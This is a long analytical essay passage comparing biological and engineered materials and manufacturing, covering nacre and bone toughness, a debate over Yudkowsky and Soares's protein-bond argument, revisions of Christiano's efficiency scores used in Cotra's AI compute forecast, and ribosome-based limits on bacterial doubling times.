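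Nacre, the shiny lining of many shells, gets around this with its structure. It is about 95% aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate with a toughness (K_c) of only 0.25 MPa√m. Nacre reaches about 10 MPa√m, 40 times as high. The energy needed to extend a crack rises with the square of K_c, so breaking nacre takes roughly 2,000 times as much energy as breaking the mineral.

The aragonite forms platelets 5–8 microns wide and less than a micron thick, stacked like bricks with a very thin mortar of protein and chitin. When nacre starts to crack, the platelets slide and pull out of the mortar, and friction uses up energy. Platelets that span the crack hold it closed, and the crack also has to weave around the platelets. Sedira, Castro-Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Nacre and Nacre-Inspired Materials*, add that this toughening depends on the direction of the force, and that nacre is weakest when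 its layers are pulled apart.

The mortar must be weaker than the bricks, but not by too much. Consider a platelet of length l and thickness t, half of it on each side of a crack. The mortar grips both faces of the half that is pulling out, so it can hold with a force of about τl per unit of width, where τ is its shear strength. The platelet itself snaps at σt, where σ is its tensile strength. It slides out without snapping only if:

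l/t < σ/τ

Nacre's platelets are roughly 10–15 times as wide as they are thick, so they need to be at least 10–15 times as strong as the mortar. If the mortar were much weaker, the platelets would slide too easily and the shell would lose strength.

Bone has seven levels of structure, according to Ritchie. At the smallest levels, collagen fibrils stiffened by mineral crystals absorb energy by sliding past one another. At the scale of tenths of a millimetre, cracks turn aside when they reach the boundaries around the bone's blood channels, which makes bone much harder to break across than to split lengthwise. With age and some diseases, extra chemical links form between the collagen molecules, which stop the fibrils from sliding and make the bone brittle.

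### Engineered copies

Engineers have matched nacre's performance. In 2008 a team in California froze a suspension of aluminium oxide powder so that the growing ice pushed the powder into thin layers. They removed the ice, fused the powder and filled the gaps with a plastic. The material had a toughness of at least 30 MPa√m and was about twice as strong as nacre.

Freezing limits the size of the pieces. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2025) instead coated porous alumina spheres with a nickel salt, poured them into moulds and pressed them at up to 1,420°C (*Scalable and shapable nacre-like ceramic-metal composites based on deformable microspheres*). The spheres flattened into platelets and the salt became a nickel mortar. The best version had a bending strength of 386 megapascals and a toughness of 12.76 MPa√m. At 600°C, a temperature that would destroy nacre's proteins, versions of the material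 kept a strength of about 287 megapascals and a toughness of up to 12.99 MPa√m. *A nacre-inspired structural material with thermochromic properties and mechanical robustness* reports a strength of 290 megapascals for a composite that also changes colour with temperature.

These copies succeed partly because they start with better ingredients. Ordinary alumina has a toughness of 3–4 MPa√m. The California team's structure multiplied that by about 9 and the nickel version by about 4, whereas nacre's structure multiplies the toughness of its mineral by about 40. The nickel version is also only about 60% ceramic. Engineers still can't reproduce the shell's architecture, but their materials can outperform the shell without it.

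Jet engines already use a simpler form of the idea, in parts made of silicon carbide fibres in a silicon carbide matrix, with a weak coating of boron nitride between them. When the matrix cracks, the fibres hold it together as they pull out, even at around 1,200°C. Where toughness matters more than heat resistance or low weight, metals are much better than any natural material. Structural steel is about 14 times as tough as nacre.

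### The argument from weak protein bonds

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give a general reason why organisms fall short on strength. A protein is a chain whose folded shape is held together mostly by weak forces. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these forces to static cling and say they are ten to hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in diamond. A structure breaks at its weakest points, so flesh is weak even though its atoms could form strong bonds.

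Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution produced a material as weak as protein because it is easier to improve. If weak forces hold a protein in shape, a random mutation often gives a slightly different protein that still does roughly the same job. If strong bonds held it in place, fewer mutations would give something useful. New proteins evolve from old ones, so they inherit this weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares treat bone, the lignin in wood and the keratin in nails as special cases that selection had time to strengthen.

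Breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes about 300 kilojoules per mole. A commenter on titotal's forum post *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* puts the energy difference between a typical protein's folded and unfolded states at 21–63 kilojoules per mole. So a protein's whole shape can depend on less energy than it takes to break one of these bonds. This is why cooking an egg permanently changes its proteins without breaking their chains.

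Titotal's main objection was that the backbone of every protein is made of covalent bonds, the strong kind in which atoms share electrons. Yudkowsky replied that these don't matter if they aren't the bonds that fail. That is a good answer for soft tissue but not for proteins that carry large loads. An organic chemist who checked the post pointed out that in collagen and keratin, continuous covalent chains run the length of the fibre. Weak bonds only have to keep neighbouring chains from slipping, and there are many of them. If breaking one hydrogen bond takes about 10 kilojoules per mole, breaking thirty takes as much energy as breaking a carbon–carbon bond. So beyond a certain length, a chain will snap before it slides out.

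Kevlar works the same way. Hydrogen bonds hold its chains together side by side, yet it is about eight times as strong as structural steel. A material with mostly weak links can therefore be very strong, as long as the links share the load instead of carrying it one after another.

Yudkowsky agrees that the ionic bonds in bone are about as strong as diamond's covalent bonds, and attributes bone's weakness mainly to its irregular structure and internal fault lines. But those fault lines also stop cracks. Other commenters on titotal's post put the toughness of bone at 2–4 MPa√m, and up to 20 in places, compared with about 2 for an ordinary single crystal of diamond. A diamond skeleton would carry enormous steady loads but might shatter in a fall. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that diamond is more fragile, but say that natural selection has come nowhere near the best possible combination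 of strength and toughness.

Engineered diamond can beat bone in both strength and toughness. Researchers have reached a toughness of 26.6 MPa√m by building the crystal from very thin layers that mirror each other. A physicist in the discussion estimated that the best imaginable carbon composite would beat bone, tooth and silk by less than a factor of ten, far less than the ratio between the bond strengths. The figures in the table are roughly consistent with this estimate. Per unit of weight, single nanotubes are 1.4 to 8 times as strong as the best silk, though they are 6 to 34 times as strong as ordinary silk.

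The argument therefore explains why flesh is soft and why enzymes fail in heat, but it explains less about the strongest biological materials. Those rely on covalent chains or minerals, and the limpet tooth is close to the ideal strength of its ingredients. The main limit on these materials is the choice of ingredients. No organism is known to make structural parts from diamond or solid metal, and a cell would struggle to supply the energy for placing carbon atoms on diamond one pair at a time. Selection may not have favoured such materials anyway. Yudkowsky notes that a stronger bone is little use to an animal whose muscles tear first.

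### What organisms get in return

Weak bonds are also useful. Titotal points out that an enzyme has to grip a molecule, help it react and then let go, which would be hard if every contact were a covalent bond. Cells can cut a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, whereas recycling a broken diamond part would require a way to take it apart atom by atom.

Organisms make their materials at body temperature or below from a few common elements, mainly carbon, oxygen, hydrogen, nitrogen, calcium and phosphorus. A spider spins silk from a solution of protein in water. Steel and carbon fibre need furnaces at well over 1,000°C, which adds to their embodied energy. Biological growth is slow, however, and a mollusc can take several years to lay down less than a centimetre of nacre.

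Living materials can also repair themselves and adapt. Bone cells remove and replace damaged bone, and they thicken the parts that carry the most load. Engineers have made plastics and composites that heal, but these can usually be repaired only a limited number of times or need heat to trigger the repair, and those that can heal the most times tend to be weaker. Some strong biological materials cannot heal either. Tooth enamel, the hardest substance in the human body, cannot regrow once the tooth has formed. Limpets instead grow new rows of teeth to replace worn ones.

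## The energy needed to build bodies and machines

Organisms make strong materials without furnaces, which suggests that they use much less energy to build things than manufacturers do, but most comparisons so far leave out the energy used in construction. The best-known attempt to include it is a short unsigned document that scores machines against organs and organisms that do similar jobs.

People usually credit the document to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and the evidence supports this. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, links to it as "Paul's brief investigation" and names Christiano as a technical adviser on her first page. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Christiano links to an August 2018 article and looks back fifteen years to a 2003 camera, so he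 probably wrote the document between 2018 and July 2020, the date of Cotra's report.

His first estimate was that machines typically need two to three orders of magnitude more energy or mass than organisms to do the same job, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further two to four orders of magnitude. He wanted a more representative sample. The table gives his scores in powers of ten, so "3 worse" means a thousand times worse. The last column revises scores where newer figures or his own calculations justify a change.

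| Machine | Measure | Christiano's score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy to run | 3 worse | 1–1.5 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy to run | 1–2 worse | – |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 better | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Payback time | 4 worse | 3 worse |
| Plant turning electricity into fuel | Payback time | 2 worse | 2–3 worse |
| Computing chip | Operations per joule | 1–2 worse | 0–1 worse |
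| Computing chip | Energy to make | 4 worse | 4 worse by price, perhaps 2–3 by energy |
| Camera | Performance for its power | 3–4 worse | – |
| Moving machine | Energy to run | 2 worse | About equal |

### Turning prices into energy

For most machines, Christiano estimated the energy needed to make them from their price, by calculating how much energy the same money would buy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. A $1,000 machine therefore counts as 20,000 kilowatt-hours. Energy is usually a small part of a machine's price, and he accepted that this method could overstate evolution's lead by up to about a factor of ten.

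For organs, he counted the food energy in their fats and proteins and added 15–30% for assembly. This leaves out some of the energy a growing body uses. But predators supposedly recover about a tenth of the energy their prey ate, so he thought the true total was less than ten times his figure.

A $15,000 dialysis machine can serve 15 people, so it costs $1,000 per patient, equivalent to 20,000 kilowatt-hours. A 150-gram kidney contains about 225 kilocalories, or 0.26 kilowatt-hours. The gap is nearly five orders of magnitude, which Christiano lowered to four because he distrusted the prices of medical equipment.

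Christiano's figure for running the machine has a bigger problem. Dialysis at 2–3 kilowatts for ten hours a week averages about 170 watts. He guessed that the kidneys use 0.5 watts, in proportion to their weight, but they use much more energy per kilogram than most tissue and account for 7–10% of the body's resting energy use, or 6–8 watts. The machine therefore uses 20–30 times as much energy as the organs it replaces, not several hundred times.

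Some of the other scores don't match the calculations behind them. For energy storage, Christiano compared equipment that turns electricity into liquefied methane with a liver turning sugar into fat. By price, the equipment would take about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it cost, while the liver would take 12. The gap is three orders of magnitude, but his table lists two, perhaps because he thought the comparison was unfair to the machines.

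He gives no working at all for locomotion, where RAIBO2 roughly matches a human runner and trains do far better than any animal.

The camera score depends heavily on judgement. A 2003 camera used about ten times as much power as an eye, responded a tenth as fast and had a hundredth of the precision. Multiplying these differences puts the eye at least four orders of magnitude ahead, but Christiano called the multiplication dubious because the eye's figures describe its best performance under different conditions. For example, an eye has its full resolution only at the centre of its view.

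Kilowatt-hours of food and electricity are also not directly comparable, because food takes much more sunlight to produce. At the efficiency of a good soybean crop, a kilowatt-hour of food takes about 125 kilowatt-hours of sunlight, while a record solar panel needs about 4 to make a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If we counted all the energy from sunlight onwards, organs' advantage in manufacture would shrink by a factor of about thirty.

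### The payback of leaves and panels

Christiano used a price of $1 per watt for large solar installations and converted dollars to energy at 20 kilowatt-hours per dollar. One watt of panel generates 20 kilowatt-hours in 20,000 hours of full sun, which takes 4,000 days at five hours a day. He put the doubling time of the fastest water plants at about half a day, so the panel takes 8,000 times as long, or about four orders of magnitude longer.

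Measured in energy, however, silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, around 730 times longer than the plants. The two results differ because energy accounts for only about a tenth of the panel's price at this exchange rate. The rest covers things like labour and equipment.

Binder calculates a payback time of 1.566 years for a solar power sector in which robots replace human workers. That is also about three orders of magnitude longer than the plants' payback time, although the price might seem the better guide for a self-copying industry, which would have to supply the labour and equipment too.

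A 40-pound rooftop solar panel has 60 cells, each 156 millimetres square, and covers about 1.6 square metres with its frame, not the 10 that Christiano assumed. It therefore weighs about 11 kilograms per square metre, not 1.8. A rice leaf weighs 20–50 grams per square metre, so the panel is roughly 230–570 times as heavy for its area. Christiano estimated 50 times.

He made a mistake in the other direction when he estimated the energy in a leaf. At 20–50 grams per square metre, ten square metres of leaf weigh 200–500 grams, but he used 40 grams. He also assumed 0.2 kilocalories per gram, as in fresh spinach. Botanists normally give leaf mass per area as dry mass, and dry leaf contains about 4 kilocalories per gram. Ten square metres then contain 800–2,000 kilocalories, or 0.9–2.3 kilowatt-hours.

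The same area of panels costs $2,000, the price of 40,000 kilowatt-hours. The manufacturing gap by price is therefore a little over four orders of magnitude, not the six Christiano calculated.

These corrections also resolve a result that had puzzled him. His figures implied that a leaf recovers its own energy in about a minute, hundreds of times faster than any plant doubles, and he said he had little confidence in them. With the corrected figures, a leaf that stores 2% of the energy in full sunlight takes 5–12 hours, which is consistent with the doubling times of the fastest-growing water plants.

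The remaining gap of three orders of magnitude exists partly because panels are designed to last. Most of a panel's mass is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years. Binder calculates that a solar system built to last one year could take only days or weeks to generate the energy used to make it, but nobody has built one. The plants also have an easier task, since they float on their own water supply and produce only more plant.

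### Brains and chips

For computing, Christiano compared the brain with the V100, a chip Nvidia released in 2017. He credited the V100 with 50 trillion operations per second at 300 watts, and the brain with perhaps 1,000 trillion at 20 watts. On these figures, the brain does 300 times as many operations per joule.

He thought this overstated the difference by about a factor of ten. The V100 moves more data per operation than a brain-like program would need, and it calculates with 16-bit numbers when 8 bits would probably be enough. The figure for the brain is also at the top of his range, which starts at 100 trillion.

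Chips have since become much more efficient. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024 and no longer the company's newest, performs about 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts. This reduces the gap from a factor of 300 to about 22, or to 11 with 8-bit numbers. If the brain does only 100 trillion operations per second, the chip is roughly as efficient.

Machines are further behind biology in the energy needed to make them. Twenty V100s, enough to match the brain's 1,000 trillion operations per second, would cost about $60,000 to make, equivalent to 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. A brain's tissue contains about 2 kilowatt-hours. The difference is nearly six orders of magnitude, which Christiano reduced to five in his text, though the table lists four.

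A B200 costs roughly $6,000–7,000 to make, so the same computing power now costs about $2,800 in chips. At Christiano's exchange rate, that is 56,000 kilowatt-hours, or 28,000 times the figure for the brain. But this converts the whole manufacturing cost into energy, and only part of that cost pays for energy. If a tenth does, the gap shrinks by one order of magnitude, and if a hundredth does, by two.

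### What Cotra did with the scores

Cotra used the document to help estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. One of her six hypotheses, the "lifetime anchor", starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ operations in total. She then had to decide how much less efficient AI training would be than human learning.

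Cotra compared running a trained model to the energy an organ uses, and training the model to the energy needed to make the organ. She took Christiano's gaps between biology and machines to be 1–3 orders of magnitude in use and 3–5 in manufacture, which doesn't quite match his summary. This comparison was one of four reasons she set her median a thousand times above the human figure, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. Another was that AI models of the time already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She gave the hypothesis behind this median only a 5% probability, so errors in Christiano's table had little effect on her forecast through this estimate.

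The comparison mattered more for the penalty of one order of magnitude that she applied to the operations per second a transformative model would need. For her other evidence, she compared AI models with animals whose brains do similar amounts of computation, such as a StarCraft-playing program with a honeybee. In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked what the program and the honeybee were supposed to be equally impressive at.

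David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, later questioned whether the scores had any bearing on AI. He pointed out that dialysis machines, solar panels and the V100 had little to do with how good machine learning algorithms were in 2020, and argued that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

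That isn't right for chips. Christiano notes that a processor from 2000 did 500 million operations per second at 20 watts, making it about two million times less energy-efficient than the brain, while the V100 is 300 times less efficient. But Schneider-Joseph is right about the main point, because even the chip rows measure hardware, and a chip uses the same energy per operation whether it runs a good algorithm or a bad one.

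A forecaster can apply the gaps to AI only if they would be similar for a new problem. Christiano found them surprisingly consistent, but the revised scores run from ten times better than biology to at least a thousand times worse. ATP synthase is about 90% efficient, so evolution is not far from the physical limit everywhere. If it were, and engineers were too, the gap might depend mostly on how thoroughly each had searched, which could make it similar across problems. The sample is also small, with only nine rows that one person picked.

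### The minimum energy for a kilogram of material

The manufacturing gaps might come from the materials or from how engineers process them. We can separate the two by comparing the embodied energy of common materials with the minimum energy physically required to make them.

Embodied energy is the energy needed to make a kilogram of a material from raw resources. The thermodynamic minimum is the difference in free energy between the material and its natural source, such as an ore. For example, splitting 102 grams of aluminium oxide into metal and oxygen takes at least 1,582 kilojoules and yields 54 grams of aluminium, so the minimum for aluminium is 29 megajoules per kilogram. The same calculation for iron oxide gives 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron.

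Binder compared the energy used to make 123 materials with the minimum energy needed to make them. Most of the minimums are between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The table gives the values he uses for some common materials when the factories run on electricity.

| Material | Energy used today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
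| Aluminium | 76 | 29 | 2.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| Polypropylene | 28 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero | – |

The best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed this. Going lower usually requires more equipment, such as extra stages for recovering heat, which also takes energy and money to build. Published figures for industrial energy use are often higher because they count the fuel burned to generate electricity instead of the electricity itself.

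Copper's minimum energy is negative because burning the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than is needed to free the metal. But miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of copper, and crushing that rock takes far more energy than the chemistry. Producing titanium still takes far more energy than the minimum because every attempt to replace the standard process has failed.

Engineers can't hope for large energy savings on steel, aluminium or common plastics with any technology, unless they use less of these materials or start from scrap. No organism does better. A kilogram of dry protein contains about 17 megajoules, which is more than it takes to make a kilogram of steel. Living tissue contains only about 4–6 megajoules per kilogram because most of it is water.

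### Structure is where organisms lead

If bulk materials take this little energy to make, they can't explain gaps of thousands of times or more. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes 21 kilowatt-hours. At Christiano's exchange rate, the $3,000 it cost to make a V100 corresponds to 60,000 kilowatt-hours. Even if the card were a solid kilogram of aluminium, nearly all of its cost would come from processing the material in the factory.

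A simpler product has the same problem. Purifying aluminium oxide, an ordinary mineral, takes at least 0.02 megajoules per kilogram. Depositing it as a moisture barrier about a micron thick takes around 200, or 10,000 times the minimum. The extra energy goes into placing the material precisely in a thin, even layer.

Organisms do this kind of work constantly and with little energy. A growing leaf fills itself with membranes a few nanometres thick without vacuum chambers or clean rooms. By Christiano's estimate, assembling an animal's fats and proteins takes only 15–30% as much energy as they already contain. He suspected that the body's advantage in assembly was larger than his scores suggest, because the scores also count the energy needed to supply the ingredients. If that energy were left out for both bodies and machines, he thought the body's advantage would grow by about another factor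 of ten.

For fine structure, biological performance is a floor for engineered systems, and there is little evidence that it is a ceiling. Cells arrange matter at the scale of nanometres using less energy than the matter itself contains, which proves that machinery can do this. But the proof covers only the soft, wet materials that cells use, and factories would need their own methods to be as energy-efficient with silicon or metal.

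## How fast living things can copy themselves

Cells build fine structure with little energy, and some do it quickly. *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from coastal mud and seawater, can double in about ten minutes in a rich broth. If one cell weighing a trillionth of a gram could keep that up, its descendants would outweigh the Earth after about 22 hours. The food runs out long before then, so a doubling time is of little use without the growth conditions.

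### Why ribosomes set the pace

Before a bacterium splits in two, it has to copy its DNA and double its stock of everything else. More than half of its dry mass is protein, all of it made by ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into chains in the order a gene specifies. A bacterial ribosome consists of about 50 proteins and three molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. An *E. coli* ribosome can add at most about 20 amino acids per second, and it slows down when building blocks are scarce, according to *An optimal regulation of fluxes dictates microbial growth*.

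*E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, although copying its DNA takes 38. It has 4.6 million pairs of DNA letters, and two sets of enzymes copy them at about 1,000 pairs per second each. DNA copying doesn't limit how fast the cell divides because each round can start before the last one ends. The cell can't get around the time needed to make ribosomes in this way. A cell with more ribosomes makes protein faster, but it also needs more new ribosomes before it can divide. *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth* proposes that this sets a firm limit on the growth rate.

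*Genome concentration limits cell growth and modulates proteome composition in Escherichia coli* cites estimates that most parts of the cell other than ribosomes have at least ten times the capacity that growth requires. But it also finds that growth can depend on how much DNA a cell has for its size, so ribosomes may not be the only constraint.

### The ribosome limit

Suppose a cell has R ribosomes, each with N amino acids in its proteins. A share f of the ribosomes are working at any moment, and each of those adds k amino acids per second. A share φ of this work goes into proteins for new ribosomes. The number of ribosomes then grows according to:

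dR/dt = (k × f × φ / N) × R

This is exponential growth, so the doubling time is at least:

T = 0.693 × N / (k × f × φ)

*Ribosome Composition Maximizes Cellular Growth Rates in E. coli* (Kostinski and Reuveni, 2020) collects the values for *E. coli* in six growth media. Each ribosome contains 7,536 amino acids, and about 85% of ribosomes are working at any time. In the richest medium, they add 22 amino acids per second, and ribosomal proteins make up 23.1% of the cell's protein. The formula then gives a doubling time of 20 minutes, which matches the measured growth rate of 2.1 per hour. The lowest values in the range, 12 amino acids per second and 7.8% ribosomal protein, give 109 minutes. Fast-growing cells therefore have more ribosomes and run them faster, as the Max Planck Institute of Colloids and Interfaces' *Pushing and shoving* describes.

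The match is less impressive than it sounds, because φ is a measurement of what the cell already does. The limit depends on how large φ could be. If all the cell's protein were in ribosomes, and every ribosome worked constantly at 22 amino acids per second, the cell would double in four minutes.

*Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* (Széliová, Müller and Zanghellini, 2024) gives the limit as six minutes, the time one ribosome needs to make a full set of its own proteins. The two figures differ because of compounding. If every ribosome had to make a whole new one by itself, the number of ribosomes would double every six minutes. But the proteins are separate chains, so many ribosomes can each make one at the same time. New ribosomes can then start work sooner and help make the next ones. Széliová and colleagues cite an earlier argument by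 Reuveni's group that this is why ribosomes consist of many proteins of similar length.

Besides ribosomes, real cells need proteins to bring in food and enzymes to turn it into energy and amino acids. With *E. coli*'s fastest ribosomes, a cell that put half its protein into ribosomes would double in just over nine minutes. *Vibrio natriegens* would need 47% of its protein in ribosomes to double in ten minutes.

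*Vibrio natriegens* may have faster ribosomes than *E. coli*. In *Vibrio natriegens genome‐scale modeling reveals insights into halophilic adaptations and resource allocation*, Coppens, Tschirhart and colleagues (2023) report that it grows at 1.6 per hour on glucose with 22.6% of its protein in the machinery for making protein. *E. coli* grows at 0.74 per hour with 21%. The same amount of machinery therefore makes protein about twice as fast in *Vibrio natriegens*. Some of this difference may arise because *E. coli*'s ribosomes are short of building blocks on glucose, so their top speeds may differ by less. *Vibrio natriegens* also has 11 sets of the genes for ribosomal RNA, compared with seven in *E. coli*.

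### The RNA in a ribosome

RNA makes up two-thirds of a bacterial ribosome's mass. The enzyme RNA polymerase makes this RNA, and ribosomes make the polymerase, which creates a second loop with its own speed limit. In *Speed Limit for Cell Growth*, a commentary on Kostinski and Reuveni's paper, the physicist Stefan Klumpp explains that this limit is the geometric mean of the time a ribosome takes to make its share of RNA polymerases and the time a polymerase takes to make the RNA for one ribosome.

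An RNA polymerase adds 85 letters per second, so it takes 54 seconds to make the 4,566 letters of RNA in one ribosome. But even in the richest medium, only 31% of polymerases are active, about 65% of those are making ribosomal RNA, and polymerase makes up less than 2% of the cell's protein. At these values, the RNA loop also limits growth to about 2.1 per hour.

A ribosome with more protein would slow the protein loop, and one with more RNA would slow the RNA loop. Kostinski and Reuveni calculated that *E. coli* grows fastest when protein makes up about a third of the ribosome, as it actually does, and got the same result in all six growth media. Mitochondria, which descend from bacteria, offer some support. Their ribosomes don't make their own proteins, so the protein loop doesn't apply, and these ribosomes contain far more protein than bacterial ones. Kostinski and Reuveni say that direct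 proof is still missing and propose an experiment in which bacteria would evolve ribosomes that no longer make their own proteins.

Széliová and colleagues explain the ribosome's mix of RNA and protein differently. In their model of a cell, RNA always takes fewer resources to make than protein, so the fastest-growing cell would have ribosomes of pure RNA. A mixture gives the fastest growth only when the model includes the breakdown of RNA. Cells destroy about 10% of their ribosomal RNA even when growing at their fastest, and the ribosome's proteins help protect the rest. This disagreement about the reason for the ribosome's protein content does not affect the protein limit.

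### An estimate from physical constants

Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, tried to derive the properties of cells from constants such as the charge and mass of the electron. They began with the energy needed to make a gram of cell. It takes 13.6 electronvolts to pull the electron off a hydrogen atom, and a chemical bond is about three times as long as that atom's radius, which gives a bond energy of about 4.5 electronvolts. An average atom in a cell weighs about as much as 13 protons. If the cell has to make one new bond per atom, then:

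yield = mass per atom / energy per atom ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵ grams per joule

In a rich broth the cell gets its amino acids ready-made and needs only about one new bond for every ten atoms, so the estimated yield is ten times higher. Measured yields for a wide variety of single-celled organisms are around 10⁻⁴ grams per joule, between the two estimates. At that yield, making a kilogram of dry cells takes about 10 megajoules, slightly less than making a kilogram of carbon steel with electricity. The figure for cells includes only the energy in ATP, not the energy lost in making ATP from food.

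Speed is harder to estimate. Two molecules react only if they meet with enough energy to cross a barrier ΔE, and the share of meetings with that much energy is about e^(−ΔE/kT). Mehta and Kondev calculate that an amino acid could reach a given target in the cell at most 2 billion times per second. They then ask how long a ribosome would take to make the 7,400 bonds in its own proteins.

| Energy barrier (eV) | Bonds per second | Shortest doubling time |
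|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | About 700 | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 | About 15 | 8 minutes |
| 1.0 | About 10⁻⁷ | Roughly 3,000 years |

The middle row is close to the real figures for *Vibrio natriegens*, but the argument gives no particular reason to choose 0.5 electronvolts. Mehta and Kondev consider barriers from 0.4 to 1.1 electronvolts, and each extra 0.06 electronvolts makes the reaction ten times slower. They acknowledge that this uncertainty prevents sharper predictions. Their calculation does suggest that a chemical self-copier with a good enough catalyst could double in seconds. I would read even the ten seconds as a rough guide, because a better catalyst might lower the barrier further.

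When food is scarce, cell growth is limited instead by how fast energy-rich molecules drift towards the cell. Mehta and Kondev estimate a minimum doubling time of 42 days for bacteria that live on scarce nitrite, and 1 to 100 years for bacteria deep in the ocean crust. Both figures agree with observations.

### Does heat limit growth?

A process that releases a lot of heat is hard to reverse. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, used this connection to find the minimum heat that a self-copying system must release. Let g be the rate at which it copies itself, and δ the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. England's bound is:

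entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ)

The entropy here is the heat released divided by kT, plus any change in the materials' disorder. On this account, systems that copy themselves faster or last longer must release more heat.

England applied the same reasoning to *E. coli*. A cell contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links between amino acids, and each one would last about 600 years in water. From the chance that they would all break within one 20-minute division, England estimated that the cell must release at least 42 kT of heat per bond. It releases 220 kT per bond, less than six times the minimum. England's 2012 preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, calculated the chance differently and put the ratio below three.

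By England's formula, the minimum heat depends on the logarithm of the division time, so a cell that divided in two minutes instead of 20 would need only about an eighth more heat. The heat limit therefore does not restrict *E. coli* to growing at most six times faster. England notes that *E. coli* might be able to grow dramatically faster while producing the same heat, but expects its slowest reactions to limit growth much more tightly. MIT News reports that England saw the potential for faster growth as a possible opening for engineers who want faster-dividing bacteria.

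Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the bound doesn't constrain growth rates at all. Suppose a molecule X copies itself by turning an ingredient A into another X. There are two routes between A and X, because X can help with the change or A can turn into X unaided. Both routes can run backwards. They connect the same two states, so thermodynamics requires the same ratio for each:

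copying / reverse copying = unaided formation / unaided decay

If X disappears mostly through unaided decay rather than reverse copying, the equation requires that new X also form mostly unaided rather than by copying. X would then not really be a self-copier. A population therefore can't both grow by copying itself and decay into its original ingredients at a constant rate per individual, although England's formula assumes it does.

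Real organisms avoid the contradiction because death doesn't reverse division. A dead bacterium doesn't turn back into broth and oxygen, so the death rate doesn't determine the heat released by division. About one *E. coli* cell in 2,000 dies per generation. Putting that death rate into the formula gives a minimum heat of 7.6 kT for a whole division, less than the cell gets from one molecule of ATP. The real cell produces about 50 billion times as much entropy.

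England's other example, an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour, has the same problem. England estimated its decay from how quickly water breaks RNA, which takes about four years per link. But reverse copying uses pyrophosphate instead of water, and when there is plenty of it, the reaction can remove an RNA letter in about a minute.

Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality relating heat to the chance of a process running backwards. England's 42 kT per bond could still be a valid minimum, but only if a cell is less likely to turn back into food than to have all its peptide bonds broken by water. That seems plausible to me, but nobody can measure either chance. Neither Kolchinsky nor England thinks that heat limits how fast *E. coli* grows.

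Cossetto, Rodenfels and Sartori (2025), in *Thermodynamic dissipation constrains metabolic versatility of unicellular growth*, collected 504 growth experiments from eight decades of research, covering more than 70 species and over 100 combinations of food and waste products. The biomass a microbe makes from one mole of food varies by a factor of 1,000, but the free energy it loses per unit of biomass varies much less. The median loss is about 500 kilojoules per mole of carbon in the new cells, or roughly 21 megajoules per kilogram of dry biomass.

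This energy loss per gram does not depend on how fast the cells grow. It is a typical value, not a minimum. Microbes that make methane from hydrogen and CO₂ lose about three times as much, and the middle half of the values spans 350 kilojoules. MPI-CBG's *Cracking organisms' energy code* reports that the cause of the pattern is not yet known. Most of the experiments also recorded yields without any timescale, so they provide little evidence about speed limits.

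Some cells may waste less energy per second when they grow faster. *A Trade-off between Force and Flow May Lead to Reduced Entropy Production* (Droste, Remeijer and colleagues, 2025) models a cell that switches to a pathway with a smaller energy drop. That pathway uses fewer kinds of enzyme, so the cell can make more of each and process food faster.

### Doubling times from bacteria to rats

The figures for bacteria in broth and for the two groups of starved microbes come from Mehta and Kondev. Those for growth on glucose are calculated from the growth rates in Coppens and colleagues. The cyanobacterium and the duckweed are among the fastest growers of their kind in laboratory cultures. The animal figures are for whole populations with unlimited food and no predators, and are based on typical rates of survival and reproduction.

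| Organism | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | Rich broth | 10 minutes |
| *E. coli* | Rich broth | 20 minutes |
| *Vibrio natriegens* | Glucose and minerals | 26 minutes |
| *E. coli* | Glucose and minerals | 56 minutes |
| Cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus* UTEX 2973 | Strong light, extra CO₂, about 40°C | 1.5–2 hours |
| Duckweed *Wolffia microscopica* | Artificial light, dissolved minerals | 29 hours |
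| Fruit fly | 25°C, unlimited food | About 2 days |
| Brown rat | Laboratory, unlimited food | About 47 days |
| Ammonia-eating archaea | Very little food | 1 day to several months |
| Bacteria in the deep ocean crust | Almost no food | Years |

If each female fruit fly leaves 200 surviving daughters and a generation takes 14 days, the population grows at a rate of ln(200)/14, or 0.38 per day. At that rate it doubles every 1.8 days.

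The duckweed's figure also narrows the gap between water plants and silicon panels to a factor of about 300, down from the 730 implied by Christiano's half-day doubling time.

### Why growth on sunlight is slower

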